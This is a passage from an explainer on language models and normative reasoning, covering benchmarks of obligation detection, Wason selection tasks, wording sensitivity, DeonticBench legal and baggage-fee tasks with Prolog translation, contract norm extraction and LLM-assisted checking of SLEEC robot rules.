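Whether GPT-4o's answers show a bias depends on which question it is given. "Deontic" is a technical term, and a linguist might apply it to almost any sentence in which someone says they must do something. When Park and colleagues instead asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o said yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without a keyword. The keywords still affected some of the other models' answers.

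GPT-4o's answers on sentences without keywords may be the bigger problem for an agent, because job descriptions and household routines often state duties without words like "must". Another dataset contained duties that come with a role, such as a laboratory technician keeping samples sealed until testing. People gave these sentences an average rating of 3.11 even without "must", but GPT-4o classified only 6% of them as deontic.

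To correct this, Park and colleagues added four labelled examples to the prompt and asked the model to explain its reasoning. One example of a sentence without a real obligation was "Employees have to relax and watch a movie tonight!" With this prompt, the six models classified an average of 28% of the everyday sentences with keywords as obligations, down from 88%, and still recognised about 95% of the role-based duties. GPT-4o's rate for the everyday sentences fell from 62% to 8%, but the examples alone reduced it to 6%. Its starting rate was much lower than the 98% in the main experiment, another sign that the result depends on the set-up.

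Keywords had less influence when models had to decide whether a duty still applied. In one of 110 scenarios, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank, but a family emergency calls them out of town. Adding "must" to such scenarios changed the models' answers only slightly and in no consistent direction.

### Which cards to turn over

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in 1966 to study how people check if-then rules. Suppose the rule is "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". Each of four cards describes one occasion, with one side showing whether there was blood and the other whether the nurse wore gloves. The task is to turn over only the cards that could reveal a violation.

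| Visible side | What the hidden side could show | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Blood | no gloves, which would be a violation | yes |
| No blood | nothing relevant, since the rule doesn't apply | no |
| Gloves | nothing relevant, since gloves are always allowed | no |
| No gloves | blood, which would be a violation | yes |

Fewer than 10% of people choose the right cards when given abstract rules about letters and numbers. They typically pick the two cards that the rule mentions. People do better when the rule is a norm. An inspector deciding which incomplete records to investigate faces the same task.

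Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine models 80 problems with norms and 80 with arbitrary rules. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right cards. These are some of the scores with the plain prompt:

| Model | Norms | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 98.8% | 60% |
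| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 67.5% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |

All nine models did better on norms than on arbitrary rules with every prompt. Abe and colleagues see a parallel with people, but the arbitrary rules differ from the norms in more than the word "must". They link unrelated things, such as multiples of three and musical instruments, so the models may have done better on the norms simply because their content made more sense.

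Many of the errors show what psychologists call matching bias, a tendency to pick whatever the rule mentions and ignore "not". In one problem, a lawyer needs to file a document if a car is *not* in front of the building. Gemma 3 27B chose the card with the car in front of the building.

Matching bias makes violations of obligations harder to find than violations of prohibitions. A rule that visitors must not enter a room mentions what an offender does, which is enter, but a rule that they must enter doesn't mention staying outside. Llama 3.3 picked the offender's card in every prohibition problem but in only 47.5% of the obligation problems, while the larger gpt-oss model and both Qwen3 models picked it every time. Matching bias might also help explain why models did better on prohibitions in the household stories.

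Abe and colleagues left out rules that give permission. If a visitor is *allowed* to enter when the lamp is on, nobody can violate the rule, so there is no card to turn over. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a model can tell a permission from a duty. An agent that confused them might treat a visitor who stayed outside as having broken the rule.

### One norm, several wordings

Rewording a question can also reverse a model's verdict. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) compared answers to positive and negative forms of ethical questions, including one about robbing a store. When the question said that someone should do something, open-source models endorsed the action 29% of the time. When it said that they should *not* do it, the models disagreed 80% of the time, which amounts to endorsing the action. Commercial models gave similar answers to the positive questions but endorsed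 the actions much less often in the negative form.

An agent built on a model with this weakness could reach opposite verdicts on the same act, depending on whether the prompt was "Is this right?" or "Is this wrong?" People could exploit this. For example, if a fish auction used such a model to settle disputes, a buyer with an unpaid bill could test several descriptions of the nonpayment and submit one that produced a favorable verdict.

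A solver for SDL would not have this problem. It can derive P*p* from O*p*, and it treats "not permitted" and "obligatory not to" as equivalent. However, somebody still has to decide whether "you can choose to" means permitted or optional, and if they choose wrongly, the solver will consistently apply the wrong norm.

Designers who use a language model directly could use a fixed wording for each question, define "permitted" in the prompt and test the model on that exact wording. For important decisions, the software could also ask the model two logically equivalent questions and refer the case to a person if the answers conflict. This check would require more calls to the model and would miss any error the model makes in both wordings.

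## Taxes, baggage fees and housing law: answering directly or writing a program

The tests of deontic inference stated each norm in a sentence or two. Real rulebooks run to many pages, and most of their provisions are irrelevant to any one case. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests models on longer rules, with 6,232 tasks from four areas of American law and business. A model can answer directly or translate the rules and facts into a Prolog program for a solver to run, and neither method was better overall.

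| Area | Tasks | Hard subset | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax, amounts | 100 | 35 | how much tax someone owes |
| Federal tax, yes or no | 276 | 30 | whether a claim about a case follows from the law |
| Airline baggage | 300 | 80 | the price of a trip with all baggage fees |
| Immigration appeals | 242 | 28 | whether the appeal succeeds |
| Housing law | 5,314 | 78 | the answer to a yes/no question about a state's law |

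The benchmark uses "deontic" loosely. The example programs contain no operators for obligation or permission, and an airline's fee for a heavy bag is a price, not a sanction, so Chisholm's problem doesn't arise.

### Linda's luggage

In one baggage case, Linda flies business class from Charlotte to Phoenix on a $186 ticket, with a small backpack and four large bags. The backpack travels free in the cabin. Two of the large bags are free, the third costs $150 and the fourth $200. There is also a surcharge for any bag that is oversized or overweight, and if a bag is both, only the larger surcharge applies. The weight limit is 50 pounds for the bags she pays for and higher for the two free ones.

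| Bag | Length + width + height | Weight | Surcharge as a free bag | Surcharge as a paid bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 in | 95 lb | $200 | $200 |
| 3 | 80 in | 74 lb | $200 | $200 |
| 4 | 63 in | 54 lb | $30 | $100 |
| 5 | 88 in | 52 lb | $200 | $200 |

Linda should therefore use one of her free places for bag 4. Her surcharges then come to $630, and the trip costs 186 + 350 + 630 = $1,166. If she pays for bag 4, the trip costs $1,236.

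A model that answers directly receives the policy and the case, and works through these steps in words. A model that takes the other route writes a program, which might include these lines (simplified from the reference program):

```
bag(4, 37, 16, 10, 54).

base_fee(1, 0).
base_fee(2, 0).
base_fee(3, 150).
base_fee(N, 200) :- N >= 4.

surcharge(Bag, paid, Fee) :-
    bag(Bag, L, W, H, Pounds),
    Size is L + W + H,
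    oversize(Size, A),
    overweight(Pounds, 50, B),
    Fee is max(A, B).
```

Here `:-` means "if", and words that begin with a capital letter are variables. The first line records the measurements and weight of bag 4. The next four give the basic fees, and the last rule calculates the surcharge for a paid bag. Further rules list the surcharges, try every choice of two free bags and keep the lowest total.

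The solver won't make arithmetic errors. But if the model adds the two surcharges instead of taking the larger one, the solver will calculate a total of $1,566, $400 too much.

### Results on the hard cases

For tax amounts and baggage, the score is the percentage of answers within a dollar of the correct one. For the yes/no tasks, it is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two answers. Suppose eight out of ten claims are true and a model always answers "true". Its accuracy is 80%, but its F1 out of 100 is about 89 for "true" and 0 for "false", so its macro-F1 is about 44. Coin-toss guesses would score about 50 if the two answers were equally common.

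| Task | Model | Direct | Program, no examples | Program, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage | o3 | 37.8% | 18.5% | 90.8% |
| Baggage | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 85.8% |
| Tax amounts | o3 | 33.5% | 44.4% | 15.2% |
| Tax amounts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2% | 21.9% | 21.6% |
| Tax, yes or no | o3 | 59.5 | 32.3 | 29.5 |
| Tax, yes or no | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
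| Immigration | o3 | 52.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| Immigration | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Housing | o3 | 20.8 | 39.6 | 43.0 |
| Housing | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |

Examples probably help so much with baggage because every case uses the same airline policy. An example program already contains most of the rules, so the model mainly has to replace the example's bags with those in the new case. The tax cases also share one set of statutes, but they draw on different parts of it. On tax amounts, o3 did much worse with examples than without them.

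The hard subsets are small, so the 95% intervals are wide. For baggage, o3's interval is 26% to 49% when it answers directly and 84% to 96% when it writes a program with examples, so the difference is clear. For tax amounts, its interval is 20% to 49% when it answers directly and 29% to 60% when it writes a program without examples. These intervals overlap, so either method could be better.

The choice of hard cases also affects the comparison. Dou and colleagues had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two programs for every task. A task was a candidate for the hard subset if at least one of the six programs failed, and people then removed noisy or ambiguous cases. The hard subsets are biased against programs because no cases were selected for the failure of direct answers. Claude's score of 70.0 with direct answers and 28.7 with programs therefore doesn't show that direct answers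 are better for yes/no tax questions in general. The success of programs on baggage fees is more convincing because it came despite this bias.

On the housing questions, all eight general-purpose models scored between 17 and 32 when they answered directly, far below random guessing, so they must usually have given the opposite of the reference answer. Some questions may be hard, but some reference answers may be debatable. One benchmark question is whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court. The reference answer is "yes", but a careful reader might answer "only in some places", because the statutes give several courts jurisdiction and make the municipal court a proper place to start where the district court isn't operating.

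### Wrong answers and missing answers

If a program fails to run, the user at least knows that something is wrong, while a wrong direct answer usually comes with no warning. DeonticBench counts a program that doesn't run as a wrong answer, so its scores don't reflect this difference.

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) counted the two kinds of failure separately on all 100 tax-amount cases. They also tried asking a model twice and accepting an answer only if both attempts agreed.

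| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | direct | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | program | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | direct | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | program | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | two direct answers that agree | 73 | 9 | 18 |

Both models gave fewer wrong answers when they wrote programs, but GPT-5 also gave far fewer right ones. Of the 66 GPT-5 programs that produced an answer, 13 were wrong, so an answer from one of its programs was only slightly more likely to be right than one of its direct answers. Asking GPT-5 directly twice gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than having it write a program.

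The number of errors matters less to a taxpayer than their cost. Jurayj and colleagues counted $270 for each missing answer, which is what an average American spends on filing taxes. They counted overpayments in full and added 20% of any large underpayment, to match the legal penalty. By this measure, o3 cost $6,432 per return when it answered directly and $47 when it wrote programs, so some of its direct answers must have been wrong by very large amounts. GPT-5 cost $123 with programs and $219 with two matching direct answers, but the second figure is so uncertain that the direct method could be cheaper.

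These cases are also simpler than real tax returns. They use nine sections of the tax code, which the dataset's creators edited to remove ambiguity. The creators also translated the statutes and all the cases into Prolog by hand, and a solver answers every question correctly from their translation. Jurayj and colleagues also tested models that were given the translated statutes and similar translated cases, so that they had to translate only the facts of the new case. With this help, which depends on manual encoding, ordinary chat models did better than reasoning models, reversing the earlier order.

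### Errors in the translation

Because a solver guarantees only that its answer follows from the program, combining it with a model moves the errors into the translation, as happened with the traffic rules. Dou and colleagues classified the errors in hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt. These are the results for programs written with examples:

| Task | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Wrong calculation or threshold | Programming bug |
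|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 31% | 42% | 22% | 6% |
| Tax, yes or no | 55% | 45% | – | – |
| Baggage | – | – | 100% | – |
| Immigration | 43% | 12% | – | 42% |
| Housing | 97% | – | – | 3% |

Programming bugs are common only in the immigration cases. Most other failures come from well-formed programs that contain the wrong rule, fact or formula. Calculation errors also arise in the translation, because the solver performs whatever calculation the program specifies. In the baggage cases, calculation errors include failing to find the cheapest combination of bags.

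A program can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. One immigration case concerns a bond, a guarantee that a foreign national would appear when the authorities asked for him. He didn't appear, and the person who had posted the bond appealed against losing it. The legal test is whether the violation was substantial, which depends on its extent, whether it was intentional, and whether the person acted in good faith and tried to comply. In the reference program as printed, the appeal can succeed only if the foreign national appeared, so the program treats an accident and a deliberate breach alike. Under another of its rules, a defect in an official notice is no defence, and one condition for applying that rule is that the person has raised the defence. The program returns "dismissed", which matches the real decision, so it counts as correct.

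The model o3 wrote the reference programs. Dou and colleagues kept each program that ran without errors and gave the known answer, and experts checked only a sample. A lawyer who read the bond program could find the bad rules, which is an advantage over an answer without a program, but only if someone reads the program.

Training on such programs has similar limits. Dou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on the reference programs, then rewarded it for writing programs that gave the right answer, so a program like the one about the bond would have earned the full reward. With examples in the prompt, the model's score on baggage fees rose from 15.9% to 60.4%, but its score on tax amounts stayed below 10%.

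### Newer results

There seem to be no published DeonticBench scores for the frontier models released since the summer of 2026. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) report the latest scores in *DAR*, where the newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. They gave an agent the rules in a file it could search with ordinary commands, and let it run Python for calculations. In the more elaborate of their two main set-ups, GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% on the hard tax amounts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%.

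They conclude that this method helps frontier models but harms weaker open-source ones. The open-source models did fall to almost zero on baggage. However, about a quarter of their attempts in this set-up timed out after ten minutes, and the largest Qwen3.5 model rose from 53% to 77% on tax amounts, higher than any GPT or Claude model. The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. When GPT-5.1 answered the hard baggage cases directly, it scored 86.3% in this study but 28.4% in the original benchmark, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

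A system from October 2026 did much better by checking each step of the translation. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn tax forms and their instructions into programs. They compared the results, cell by cell, with tax returns that people had prepared, and had the system repair the part of the program that caused each mismatch. The best language model alone was 66% accurate, whereas the full system got all 51 returns in a separate test right. With only 51 returns, the true error rate could still be up to about 6%. The method also needs reliable worked examples, which exist for tax forms but not for most norms.

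### Extracting norms from contracts

Contracts suit normative multi-agent systems better than tax forms do, because they state what named parties owe each other. *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT* (Haque and Singh, 2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract norms from 150 contract clauses, mostly about ending or transferring an agreement. For each norm, the model had to give the type (commitment, prohibition, authorization or power), the two parties, the condition and the outcome. As in the auction, a power is the ability to change norms, for example by cancelling an order.

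Haque and Singh found many good extractions but also several recurring kinds of error:

| Error | In the contract | What the model extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Permission treated as duty | a party may end the agreement after a change of control | a commitment to end it, as well as the permission |
| Missing details | the agreement runs until 18 March 2021, unless a party gives 30 days' notice | neither the date nor the notice period |
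| Misread "and" | a company may transfer the contract if the buyer has similar resources and takes over its obligations | the first condition as the condition, the second as the outcome |
| Invented content | "VS", which stands for VirtualScopics | "Vendor Services" |

The example with "VS" contains a more serious error, which they don't mention. The clause stops VS from referring work to other providers unless a company called PPD declines it. The model made PPD's refusal the condition that triggers the ban. An agent that followed this norm would refuse to refer work exactly when the contract allows it.

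Their standard for a correct answer is also inconsistent. They define the right to terminate a contract as a power, because it changes the norms between the parties. But in their example of a successful extraction, the model labels such a right an authorization. The difference would matter to a monitoring program, which has to treat the other duties as ended when a party terminates the contract.

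The study gives no error rate, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Still, none of the mistakes in the table would stop a program from running, so someone would have to find them by comparing the norms with the contract.

### Telling a checker what words mean

Language models can also help when people write the rules themselves. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, worked with a rule language called SLEEC, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Lawyers, philosophers and others can use it to write rules for a robot or an app, and a solver then looks for conflicts. Two of the rules might be:

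```
when BatteryLow then MuteNotifications
when BatteryLow then SendUserWarning
```

People know that a device can't warn its user while its notifications are muted, but the solver can't infer this because it treats the names of the two events as arbitrary labels. It has to be given the fact that the events contradict each other, which GPT-4 supplied when Feng and colleagues asked it.

Their method has four steps:

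1. The language model receives the names of all the events and conditions in the rules, and proposes relations between them. For example, one event may contradict another, happen before it or imply it.
2. A program checks that the relations are consistent with each other, and removes some if they aren't. If the relations imply a new one, it asks the model to confirm it.
3. People accept or reject each remaining relation.
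4. The solver checks the rules again, using the accepted relations.

In nine existing projects, including a care robot and a driver-monitoring system, the model and the filter produced 103 relations, of which the reviewers accepted 53. All 103 had passed the consistency check, so the check couldn't replace the reviewers. For a project about emergency vehicles and self-driving cars, the reviewers accepted only 6 of 25. With the accepted relations, the solver found 13 problems it had previously missed: six rules that always led to a conflict and seven redundant rules.

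The reviewers were co-authors of the paper, though they did not help develop the method. In a second experiment, a lawyer and a doctor wrote 57 rules for a robot that helps people with dementia, without a solver to check them. The rules contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. Groups that used the full method removed all such problems, but took at least twice as long.

This division of work makes the language model's errors easier to catch than in DeonticBench. The reviewers judged short statements about a few dozen named events before any robot acted on the rules, which took them 4 to 30 minutes per project. But they could only reject relations that the model had proposed, so the solver could still miss a conflict if the model overlooked a contradiction.

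A language model can also translate in the other direction, from a checker's output into ordinary language. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses one to explain why a checker has found an inconsistency between SLEEC rules. A bad explanation might lead someone to repair the wrong rule, but it can't change the checker's result.

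### Solvers among language-model agents

None of these systems is a society of agents that monitor and sanction each other. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), developers of language-model agents put norms in the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, and rely on the model's training for the rest. They rarely write norms in formal logic.

Some AI systems for legal reasoning divide the work between language-model agents and a solver. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) describes two of them. In SOLAR, by Sadowski and Chudziak, language-model agents turn statutes into a formal vocabulary and rules, and a symbolic agent uses a solver to apply them to the facts. In L4L, a solver checks whether a statute applies. If it finds an inconsistency, it returns the smallest set of conflicting constraints, and a language model revises the translation.

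These systems come close to combining language models with a deontic reasoner in a multi-agent system, but they use general-purpose solvers, and their agents cooperate on a legal question instead of being subject to the norms themselves. In L4L, a language model acting as judge gives the final verdict after the solver has finished. The solver's guarantee covers only the formal check, so the judge can still draw the wrong conclusion from the result.
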